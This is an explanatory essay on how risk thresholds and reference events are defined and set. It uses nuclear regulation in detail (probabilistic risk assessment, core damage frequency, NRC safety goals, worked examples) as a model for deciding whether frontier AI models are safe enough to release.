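# Reference Risk Thresholds for AI Deployment Decisions and How They Are Chosen

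## What is a reference event, and how is its frequency calculated?

Regulators in some hazardous industries judge safety by estimating how often a particular kind of accident will happen and comparing the estimate with a limit. In nuclear power the accident is usually core damage, severe damage to the fuel inside a reactor. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, repeatedly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and governments have started to legislate about those decisions. But developers, lawmakers and researchers still disagree about which bad event to count for AI, how severe it must be to count, and how often it may happen.

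A developer may know how its new model scores on a virology exam and how often it refuses dangerous requests, but those results alone don't settle whether to release it. The developer also has to name the outcome it wants to prevent, for instance a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people and that the attackers could not have carried out without the model. It then has to decide how often is too often, perhaps once in 10,000 years, and estimate how often such attacks would happen if it released the model. An estimate of 1 in 50,000 a year would be within that limit, but nobody could tell without both numbers.

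*Reference event* is a working term for the defined event. Nuclear engineers write "core damage", "top event" or "risk surrogate", depending on the document.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Much of the vocabulary comes from reactor engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An analyst who answers them ends up with a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x that it would do, and the risk is the whole list:

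R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, as many people do. For example, a machine that kills one person every year and a machine that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years both cause one expected death a year, yet a government would prepare for them quite differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the three questions as its definition of risk. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that some NRC documents still use the product, because a single figure is simpler to compare with a numerical goal. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the three-part definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

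Once the list exists, the analyst can sort it by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst scenario upwards. This gives a curve with damage along the bottom and, for each amount of damage, the chance of that much or more. Several terms from the AI debate are easiest to understand on that curve:

- A **severity threshold** is a position on the damage axis: the number of deaths or injuries, or the sum of money, at which an event starts to count.
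- A **risk threshold** is a limit with both coordinates, such as no more than 1 chance in 10,000 a year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A system meets it if its curve passes below that point.
- A **capability threshold** is not on the curve at all. It is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which a developer adds safeguards or restricts access. Developers use it as a stand-in for risk because they can test for ability directly.

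A system can meet the limit at one point on the curve and still be alarming at another. Two models might both meet the limit at 1,000 deaths while one of them is far more likely to cause an event with a million deaths. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that a single number is too small a concept for risk. A threshold therefore always discards information, but it lets people make a decision.

The developer must also state whether the curve shows total or marginal risk. *Total risk* covers every such event, whatever its cause. *Marginal risk* is the risk the AI system adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world in which attackers already have search engines and last year's models. The same system can look dangerous when judged by total risk and harmless when judged by marginal risk, and its marginal risk shrinks if the baseline already includes a competitor's equally capable model.

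Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from *hazard*, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowing boat than in an ocean liner because the liner has better safeguards. Safeguards can reduce a risk but never to zero. In these terms, capability is a hazard. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because it leaves out who the attackers are, which targets they choose and how the harm occurs.

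### Where the event sits and where the line falls

Whoever writes such a criterion chooses where to place the reference event on the path from cause to harm, and sets the *balance point*, the frequency at which the judgement changes from acceptable to unacceptable.

A reactor accident might begin when the grid fails and the backup generators fail too. The cooling pumps stop, and the core overheats until the fuel is damaged. Then the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, cracks. Radioactive material escapes, the wind carries it over a town, and years later some residents die of cancer. A regulator could count any of these events, and the NRC focuses on the deaths. In 1986 it set *quantitative health objectives* for people living near a plant: the added risk of prompt death from an accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the prompt-death risk that Americans generally face,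 and the same fraction applies to cancer deaths.

In daily work, though, NRC staff mostly calculate two events from the middle of the path. Siu and colleagues give the definitions that the agency uses:

- **Core damage frequency** is the frequency of accidents that uncover and heat the core to the point where engineers expect prolonged oxidation and severe fuel damage, in enough of the core to harm the public's health if the material got out.
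- **Large early release frequency** is the frequency of a rapid, unmitigated escape of radioactive material from the containment before emergency measures outside the plant take effect, so that early health effects are possible.

Core damage and large early release are *surrogate metrics*, quantities that are easier to calculate than the harm of concern and are used in its place. Core damage substitutes for the risk of cancer death, and large early release for the risk of prompt death.

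The result becomes less certain as an analyst goes further along the path. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the estimate of core damage as having relatively small uncertainties, because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well, and the estimate of health effects as having the largest, because it depends on things like wind speed. This is a good reason to stop at core damage, but the resulting frequency does not reflect protections that act later. A much stronger containment, for example, makes the neighbours safer but does not change the plant's core damage frequency, because containment only matters once the core is damaged.

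The same choice arises in setting an AI criterion, but the chain of events is longer and less familiar. A model has an ability, somebody gets access to the model, that person attempts an attack, the attempt succeeds, and people die. A capability threshold applies to the first step in this chain, and a threshold on deaths applies to the last.

The balance point needs a unit to be meaningful. Nuclear engineers use the reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) gives this example: 100 reactors running for 10 years make 1,000 reactor-years, so if each has a core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, the country should expect one such accident in the decade. The expected number of accidents in a country therefore grows with the number of reactors, even if every reactor meets the same limit.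 Other fields use different units. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which campaigns against building superintelligent AI), a former ExxonMobil engineer puts the highest routinely accepted risk from a single source in oil and gas at very roughly 1 chance in 10,000 a year of one death. By his account, NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission.

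Kaplan and Garrick would object to any fixed figure. In their view, no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefit that comes with it, and refuses even a small one if the same benefit is available more safely. A balance point should therefore change with the benefits and the alternatives. A regulator who fixes one in advance loses that precision, but applicants then know what they have to meet before they build.

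### When the number does not decide alone

Officials can use the comparison in two ways. They can let it decide the matter alone, so that the plant may run only if the estimate is below the limit. Or they can make a *risk-informed* decision, as the NRC says it does, and weigh the estimate together with other requirements. Siu and colleagues list these as compliance with current regulations, defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring. Defence in depth is the principle that safety should not depend on any single layer of protection. If the measures that prevent accidents fail, safety systems should limit the damage. If those fail too, the remaining layers are, in order, the containment, the distance between the plant and the nearest town, and the plan for sheltering or evacuating people.

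Suppose an operator wants to build a nuclear plant with one backup generator where others have two. The local grid fails only once in 1,000 years, and the generator fails to start one time in 50. Core damage would then occur about once in 50,000 years. An official who looked only at that number might well approve the plant, but a risk-informed regulator could still refuse, because preventing core damage after a grid failure would depend on a single generator, and because the claim about the grid might be wrong.

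A regulator can also use the estimate without setting a pass mark. Siu and colleagues cite a 1988 rule that requires plants to keep the core cool for a set period after losing all alternating-current power. The NRC wrote the rule because risk studies had shown how much such blackouts mattered. In another case, the NRC dropped a requirement for controlling combustible gas after an accident at certain plants, because analysts found that the required method would not have worked in the accidents that contributed most to the risk.

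### From initiating events to minimal cut sets

Core damage is so rare that nobody can find its frequency at a particular plant by counting past cases. *Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) instead calculates the frequency of accidents from the frequencies of their causes and the failure probabilities of the safeguards. Pipes crack and pumps fail to start often enough for engineers to keep records of these failures.

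The analysts first name the outcome they want to prevent, which for a power reactor is damage to the fuel. Then they list the *initiating events*, meaning anything that upsets normal operation and requires the safety systems to respond, such as a broken cooling pipe, an earthquake or a lost connection to the grid. They estimate how often each will occur.

Analysts draw an *event tree* for every initiating event. The tree starts with the event and forks at each system or operator action that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, which ends with either a safe plant or a damaged core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* illustrates this with a reactor that loses its normal supply of water. Five other systems could make up the loss, and their probabilities of failure are 0.95, 0.26, 0.12,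 0.32 and 0.28. (The 0.95 is for a small pump that wasn't designed for this purpose.) Although each system is unreliable on its own, multiplying the five figures gives only about a 0.3 percent chance of core damage, provided that each figure already allows for the failures before it.

The probabilities at the forks come from *fault trees*, which run in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from a failure, such as "no backup power", and works back through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The basic events at the bottom of the tree are things like a valve sticking, a pump not starting or an operator misreading a gauge. Analysts estimate the probability of operator mistakes with a separate technique, human reliability analysis, based on training, procedures and the conditions in the control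 room.

Engineers usually call the failure at the top of a fault tree its *top event*. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page also uses this term for the headings of an event tree, such as "backup power", which can confuse newcomers. The two uses are related because each of those headings gets its own fault tree.

The analyst extracts the *minimal cut sets* from the fault tree. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of those events would leave a combination that is no longer enough. The order of a cut set is the number of basic events in it. In Idaho National Laboratory's course for PRA analysts, trainees list the layers of defence that must fail in cut sets of different orders. A cut set of order one deserves immediate attention because a single basic event is enough to cause the top event.

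### A worked example

A hypothetical reactor has only one initiating event, a loss of grid power, which happens 0.05 times a year, or once every 20 years. The reactor has two backup generators, each of which fails with probability 0.02. Either generator can run the cooling pumps, but if both fail, the core is damaged.

If the generators fail independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The frequency of core damage is then 0.05 × 0.0004 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000 a year.

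Independence is a strong assumption. Both generators may draw on the same contaminated fuel tank, stand in the same basement when it floods, or suffer the same mistake by the same maintenance crew. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. Give it a probability of just 0.001. The fault tree for "no backup power" now has two minimal cut sets, one of order two (generator A fails and generator B fails) and one of order one (the shared cause), and the event tree yields these sequences:

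| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail independently | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Both generators fail from one cause | 0.05 × 0.001 | 5 in 100,000 |
| **Core damage, total** | | **7 in 100,000** |
| Core damage, and the containment fails (1 time in 10) | 0.00007 × 0.1 | 7 in 1,000,000 |

(Adding the two probabilities counts the rare overlap between them twice, but at numbers this small the error does not matter.)

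A shared cause that strikes once in 1,000 grid failures more than triples the result and accounts for five-sevenths of it. It also changes what is worth buying. A third generator of the same type would lower the first line of the table, which covers independent failures, from 2 in 100,000 to 4 in 10 million. But if the contaminated fuel or the flood can disable all three generators, the second line stays the same and the total falls only from 7 to about 5 in 100,000. Moving one generator to higher ground might lower the total more. An analyst who left out the shared cause would have reported 2 in 100,000 for two generators and predicted a fifty-fold improvement from adding a third.

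A frequency of 7 in 100,000 per reactor-year means one accident in about 14,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of 100 such reactors over 40 years, the expected number of accidents is 0.28, and the chance of at least one is roughly one in four.

### Levels 1, 2 and 3

The nuclear industry calls the calculation up to core damage a Level 1 PRA, and it is the kind regulators use most. A real Level 1 PRA includes many initiating events and adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

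Level 2 follows those sequences into the containment. The analyst asks whether tubes in the steam generator rupture, whether the molten debris settles in a form that water can cool, and how much radioactive material escapes and how fast. The example reduces all of this to a 1 in 10 chance that the containment fails. Multiplying 7 in 100,000 per year by that chance gives a large release frequency of 7 in a million per year.

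Level 3 calculates the injuries, cancers, contaminated land and economic losses the releases would cause, given the weather, the local population and the evacuation plan. If a large release would kill a particular neighbour one time in 100, that person's added risk of death is 7 in 100 million a year.

This one plant therefore has three correct results: 7 in 100,000, 7 in a million and 7 in 100 million. A limit only makes sense for the event it was set for. Applying a limit meant for deaths to core damage would shut nearly every reactor, and applying a core damage limit to deaths would allow plants that are too dangerous to live beside.

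The inputs are also inexact. The least certain in the example is the 0.001 for the shared cause, because such events are rare and there is little data on them. If the true value could be anywhere from ten times lower to ten times higher, core damage frequency is between 2.5 and 52 in 100,000 a year. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the NRC's subsidiary goal for core damage as 1 in 10,000 a year (10 in 100,000), which falls inside that range. If that goal is used as the limit, the reactor meets it on the central estimate but not on the pessimistic one.

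Analysts still use Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between *frequency*, which is how often something would happen over many real or imagined repetitions, and *probability*, which is a person's degree of confidence. A result should include both, as in "we are 90 percent confident that core damage happens less than once in 5,000 reactor-years." To produce such statements, analysts often use Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Whoever sets a limit must then specify whether it applies to the average of the results or to a more cautious figure.

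### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first people to do all this for a power reactor did it under political pressure. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, published a study of the worst accidents it could imagine. The study dealt with how severe they would be, and it helped persuade Congress to limit the industry's liability. Then, in 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling might not work as designed. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the AEC tried and failed to keep the results from the public and Congress. During the controversy, Senator Pastore asked for a probabilistic assessment of reactor safety. A first report did not supply one, and in the summer of 1972 the AEC started a new project under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts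 Institute of Technology.

Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had disagreed widely, and it was unclear whether such probabilities could be calculated reliably. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission wondered whether they dared to begin the study before they knew how to do it.

Rasmussen's team published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called by its report number, WASH-1400, in October 1975. The team used event trees, fault trees and whatever failure data it could find, and it made core damage frequency the standard measure for a reactor. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It also found that small leaks and ordinary plant disturbances contributed more to the danger than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which many engineers had focused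 on. The NRC, which had taken over regulation that year, promoted the study with striking comparisons. In its press release, it put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year.

The criticism was fierce, and in July 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall had complained about the study's Executive Summary, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method. They called the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Their complaint was about what Rasmussen's team had claimed for the numbers. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated",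 and they gave three reasons:

- For many components there were too few data.
- The team had been unable to quantify common-cause failures.
- Some of the statistical methods were simply wrong.

Other errors overstated the risk. The team did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as the crew at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done, and it used cautious assumptions from the regulations. Nobody could say whether the errors together made the estimate too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could barely check it. They judged that the Executive Summary, the only part most politicians read, described the report poorly.

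Industry-side analysts disputed some of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on two critiques published by the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, so reactors were safer than Rasmussen had calculated. Lewis's group had declined to say whether the average was too high or too low, if it was wrong at all. But the comparison also found Rasmussen's error bars too small by a factor of 13, and both reviews held that he had been far too confident in his average.

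A deeper worry is that an analyst can only list scenarios that somebody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no event tree is complete in the mathematical sense, and asked only for reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency from the fact that none has happened yet. The reasoning is sound, but a short record provides little evidence. If an unknown type of accident struck once in 100 years on average, there would still be about a 60 percent chance of seeing none in the first 50. In a dissenting footnote, one of the reviewers, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, similarly doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts are much rarer than operating experience alone could establish.

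In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable. It did not abandon PRA. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. This restriction is a problem for thresholds because errors that affect two designs alike largely cancel when an analyst compares the designs with each other, but not when the analyst compares either one with a fixed limit.

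Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a series of equipment problems and human errors melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident as a main contributor to the risk, and the official inquiries urged the NRC to make serious use of the team's method. The accident supported the team's list of scenarios but could not confirm its frequency estimates, since a single event is compatible with a very wide range of frequencies.

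### What NUREG-1150 changed

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, a 1984 NRC reference document put the uncertainty in core melt frequency at about a factor of ten for accidents that start inside the plant, not counting uncertainty about the models themselves. For accidents caused by earthquakes, fires and floods, the true frequency might be 10 to 30 times higher or lower than the estimate. The data were good for frequent failures and poor for rare ones, so the most reliable systems were the hardest to assess.

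The NRC then redid the *Reactor Safety Study*, in which Rasmussen's team had analysed two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and applied the results to a fleet of 100. The new study, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), was published in final form in 1990. It used better methods and fuller data on failures, and covered five plants in detail, including the original two. Studying more plants mattered because details of a plant's design or operation can decide which accident sequence dominates there. The NRC had also learned from the reception of the first study, so it issued a draft in 1989 and commissioned a peer review of the methods and conclusions. In the foreword to that review, the NRC explained that it wanted the review because the results would play a significant role in its policy on severe accidents.

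NUREG-1150 put the likelihood of a core melt between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 lies inside that range, but this agreement supports the estimates less than it seems to, because both teams used event and fault trees and studied two of the same plants. Checking the estimates against operating experience is slow, because with 100 reactors in operation, the range implies an average of one core melt every 100 to 1,000 years.

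## Why did nuclear regulators choose core damage, and how did they set its limit?

American law gives no figure for how safe a reactor must be. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of public health and safety and left the Atomic Energy Commission to define it. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission needed "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection before it let anyone build and run a reactor. The NRC inherited "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" as its legal standard. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the NRC's 2025 history, covers the long effort to decide what that standard means.

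The phrase "reasonable assurance" may remain after most of the rules around it are replaced. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describe a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, now under way, in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Power Magazine reports that the proposed licensing rules still base safety findings on "reasonable assurance".

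White (2024) splits the standard into two parts in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours advanced reactors. "Adequate protection" is a limit on harm, and "reasonable assurance" is confidence that the plant will stay within it. A regulator can check both at a coal plant by measurement, because the plant emits pollution every day and inspectors can order a correction when there is too much. A reactor may harm nobody for decades and then do intolerable damage in a single accident, so its regulator has to rely on an estimate made before any accident happens.

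For the industry's first 20 years nobody could make such an estimate. Engineers assumed pessimistic accidents and designed against them, and nobody directly addressed the question of how safe was safe enough. Several people proposed numerical limits anyway, and each chose a different reference event:

- In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested setting acceptable frequencies according to how much radioactive iodine an accident released.
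- In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested less than 1 in a million per reactor-year for any accident that exposed people to more than the doses in the siting rules, such as 25 rem to the whole body.
- In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same 1 in a million, but for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

The last two limits have the same frequency, but the 1976 version is less strict. It would have allowed more accidents that exceed the siting doses but kill fewer people than a plane crash.

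### Two goals and a tenth of a percent

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to state its safety philosophy openly. It did so in a 1986 policy statement, which began with two qualitative goals. The first was that nobody living near a plant should bear significant additional risk to life and health. The second was that the risk to society should be no greater than that of generating electricity by competing methods, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

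"Significant" still needed a number, and the commissioners chose the 0.1 percent of the quantitative health objectives. The NRC's staff turned both objectives, for prompt deaths and for cancer deaths, into yearly limits using national death rates:

| Cause of death | Existing risk per person per year | Limit on added risk (0.1 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
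| Cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |

The commissioners chose 0.1 percent by judgment rather than calculation. They wrote that it reflected the two goals, and that people living near a plant should have no special cause for concern. They also said that a plant slightly above 0.1 percent would not necessarily pose a significant added risk, and that no death from a nuclear plant would ever be "acceptable" in the sense of being routine or permissible. Someone who thought 1 percent or 0.01 percent better matched "no significant additional risk" could not have proved the commissioners wrong.

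The death rates have also changed since the NRC adopted them. The accident figure comes from the 1970s, when road deaths made up about half of it. White found that the rate had risen to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. Updating the figure would therefore allow reactors to pose a greater risk because more people were dying of overdoses. White doubts that overdoses belong in the total, since they may not be accidents to which the public is "generally exposed". The cancer death rate fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 1,000 in 2022, so updating that figure would tighten the limit.

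The national average also hides large differences. In 2022 the cancer death rate was 1.78 in 1,000 in Mississippi, 1.16 in Utah, and 0.92 among Asian and Pacific Islander Americans. White considers a figure between 1.5 and 2 in 1,000 cautious enough for every group, but this seems backwards, because a higher existing risk produces a looser limit. An added risk of 2 in a million is about 0.2 percent of the cancer risk of Asian and Pacific Islander Americans, twice the stated share of 0.1 percent. This difference matters little, though, because accident estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

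### Why the NRC does not count deaths

Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor. At an annual cancer death rate of 2 in 1,000, about 200 of them die of cancer each year. The health objective allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. No health survey could detect that increase, because the yearly total varies by about 14 through chance alone.

Prompt deaths would be easy to see, but they would not come at a steady rate. The limit for 100,000 people averages one death every 20 years, but in practice there would be no deaths for a very long time and then an accident that killed many people at once. A plant could therefore go 30 or 40 years without a death whether it was well inside the limit or far outside it.

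The alternative is to calculate the deaths with a Level 3 PRA, but White thinks the extra work may have little regulatory value. The NRC's staff therefore adopted three objectives that are easier to calculate:

- Core damage frequency should be below 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Large release frequency should be below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. A large release means that the core is damaged, the containment fails or the radioactive material bypasses it, and a large quantity escapes.
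- *Conditional containment failure probability*, the chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged, should be below 0.1.

A plant could meet the first and third of these objectives and still badly miss the second. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and the containment then fails one time in ten, a large release happens once in 100,000 years, which is ten times more often than the second objective allows.

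### From deaths back to core damage

White reproduces a derivation from the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007). The derivation connects core damage to the cancer objective using a Level 3 PRA of one plant, Surry Unit 1, a pressurised water reactor in Virginia with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts.

An accident at Surry could release many different mixtures of radioactive material at different speeds. To find a neighbour's yearly risk of fatal cancer from the plant, an analyst multiplies the frequency of each type of release by the chance that it would kill that neighbour, and adds up the results:

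risk = (f₁ × c₁) + (f₂ × c₂) + (f₃ × c₃) + …

Here f is how often a release of that type happens and c is the chance that it gives a particular neighbour a fatal cancer. The NRC's staff reduced this to a single multiplication by making three assumptions:

1. One type of release accounts for all of the risk, so the other terms disappear.
2. That release is the worst one in the Surry study, with a 4 in 1,000 chance of killing the neighbour.
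3. The containment always fails, so every accident that damages the core produces this release, and f is simply the core damage frequency.

The neighbour's risk is then the core damage frequency times 0.004. Setting it equal to the health objective of 2 in a million gives the highest core damage frequency that the objective allows:

0.000002 ÷ 0.004 = 0.0005

That is 5 in 10,000 a year. The staff rounded it down to 1 in 10,000 for extra caution.

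They treated prompt deaths the same way. The release they chose has about a 3 in 100 chance of killing a neighbour promptly, and dividing 5 in 10 million by 0.03 gives 1.67 in 100,000. They rounded this to a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on large early releases. Another release in the Surry results has a slightly higher chance, 3.4 in 100, but using it would have given 1.47 in 100,000, which rounds to the same limit.

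Almost every assumption makes the limits stricter than the health objectives require. At Surry, analysts expect the release used to set the core damage limit less than once in a billion reactor-years, and it accounts for about 0.2 percent of the plant's cancer risk. For all the releases in White's tables combined, a neighbour's risk of prompt death is about one-thirtieth of the health objective, and the risk of fatal cancer is less than a thousandth of it. White calls the derivation extremely conservative and says that data from another plant would probably give different limits.

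Some of that caution is useful because the estimates that operators compare with the limit are uncertain. The hypothetical reactor with two backup generators had a central estimate of 7 in 100,000 and a pessimistic one of 52 in 100,000. The pessimistic estimate is only slightly above the staff's unrounded figure of 50 in 100,000, which assumed that the containment always fails. So an operator could underestimate the likelihood of core damage severalfold, and the risk to neighbours would probably still be within the health objective.

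### The number came before the derivation

The core damage limit is older than the health objectives, although the derivation makes it look as though the NRC started from the objectives and worked out the limit. According to the NRC history, the advisory committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for a large-scale melting of the fuel in October 1980, six years before the final policy statement. The Surry results came later still, as part of the studies for NUREG-1150.

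The committee's reason had more to do with evidence than with deaths. It thought an operator would struggle to show with very high confidence that melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000, because earthquakes, sabotage and other events could make several systems fail together. It therefore wanted a separate limit on how often a melt led to a large release, so that the containment would provide some of the protection.

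The later calculation is better understood as a check, which showed that a frequency the committee thought operators could demonstrate was also strict enough to protect the neighbours, at least at a plant like Surry. The result was partly luck. If the calculation had given 1 in 10 million, no operator could have convincingly shown that it met the NRC's limit.

The committee's proposal was broader than the 1986 health objectives in other respects. Each limit had two numbers, a ceiling that a plant must not exceed and a lower goal to aim for. For cancer deaths across society, the committee compared reactors with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and proposed a ceiling of 10 deaths for nuclear power and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, and suggested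 that operators keep improving safety as long as an improvement cost less than $1 million per cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death.

None of these goals is legally binding. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001), the NRC's executive director for operations, reminded the commissioners that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", although it had influenced how the agency decides whether to require improvements at existing plants. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 2 in 10,000 would miss the goal without breaking any rule.

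### Large releases and early ones

The 1986 policy statement used large releases as its measure, but the NRC and the companies it regulates now mostly use *large early* releases, which happen before people nearby have time to leave. If the containment holds for a day and then fails, the release may be just as large, but most people nearby could have left by then.

White explains the change by the harm each measure represents. Prompt deaths happen when people receive very high doses before they can escape, so early releases match the prompt-death objective more closely. The newer limit is also looser. It allows 1 early release in 100,000 years, whereas the older one allowed 1 large release, early or late, in a million years. At the 3 in 100 chance of death from the Surry calculation, the older limit would hold a neighbour's risk to 3 in 100 million, about one-seventeenth of what the prompt-death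 objective allows.

The results for the hypothetical reactor show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Hypothetical reactor | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage per year | 7 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | Meets |
| Containment failure after core damage | 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Just misses |
| Large release per year | 7 in a million | 1 in a million | Misses by a factor of seven |
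| Large early release per year, if every release is early | 7 in a million | 10 in a million | Meets |
| Prompt death of a neighbour per year | 0.7 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million | Meets |

A regulator who used only the large release limit would reject this plant, and one who used only the core damage limit would accept it, even though the plant's risk to people living nearby is the same in both cases.

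### Why core damage works as a reference event

Core damage is a useful measure partly because very different accidents lead to it. A reactor can lose its cooling after an earthquake, a broken pipe, a grid failure or a mistake in the control room. Most of the radioactive material is inside the fuel, so a reactor accident usually has to damage the core before it can seriously harm anyone outside. A single core damage frequency can therefore combine hundreds of accident sequences.

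Core damage also comes before the stages of an accident that are hardest to calculate, and its frequency depends on equipment that engineers can test and improve. An operator whose plant exceeds the limit can add a pump or move a generator, then recalculate the frequency to see how much the change helped.

Lastly, engineers know roughly how much harm core damage can do at a large water-cooled reactor. The Surry study supplied the 4 in 1,000 figure linking an accident to a neighbour's death. Without such a figure, nobody could judge whether a limit of 1 in 10,000 was too strict or too lax. But the figure applies only to reactors of that type and size. White gives the example of a 5-megawatt microreactor, which would contain several orders of magnitude less radioactive material than Surry, so the same core damage frequency would mean far less danger.

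The link between core damage and harm to the public can change even at a single plant. During some shutdown work the containment is not in service, so the public would have much less protection if the core were damaged. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, calls the ordinary limit on large early releases impractical in these periods and lets operators use a stricter core damage limit instead, for example 1 in 100,000.

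### Regulatory Guide 1.174 and changes to a plant

Most decisions about existing reactors concern changes. An operator may want to test its generators less often, or keep a pump out of service for longer during repairs. Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes like these when they need the NRC's approval. Besides compliance, defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring, the staff require any increase in risk to be small and consistent with the intent of the safety goals. They judge "small" by the *added* frequency of core damage and of large early release:

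| Added core damage per reactor-year | Added large early release per reactor-year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early release |
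| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

The operator must meet both the core damage and the early release guidelines. If the plant's total core damage risk appears to be considerably above 1 in 10,000, the staff want the operator to look for ways to reduce it, even when the proposed increase is tiny.

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical reactor wants to test its generators less often, and that this would raise each generator's chance of failing from 0.02 to 0.022. Core damage frequency would rise by about 4 in a million, to 7.4 in 100,000. The increase is in the middle band and the total is below 1 in 10,000, so the NRC would consider the request. (The early release figures also fall in the middle band.)

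Now suppose the owner wants to save money by using one maintenance crew for both generators, which raises the chance of a shared failure from 0.001 to 0.0015. The risk of core damage rises by 2.5 in 100,000, to 9.5 in 100,000. That is still within the goal, but the NRC would not normally consider the change because the increase is too large. An operator with a relatively safe plant therefore can't simply use up the remaining room below the limit.

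A real operator would have less margin anyway, because the staff intend the guidelines for an analysis that includes fires, floods and earthquakes, and that covers low power and shutdown as well as normal operation. In the hypothetical reactor, the only thing that can go wrong is the loss of its grid connection.

The NRC chose to keep a "prudent margin" above adequate protection because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. Its staff write that it might, in theory, have let operators remove any safety measure not needed for adequate protection.

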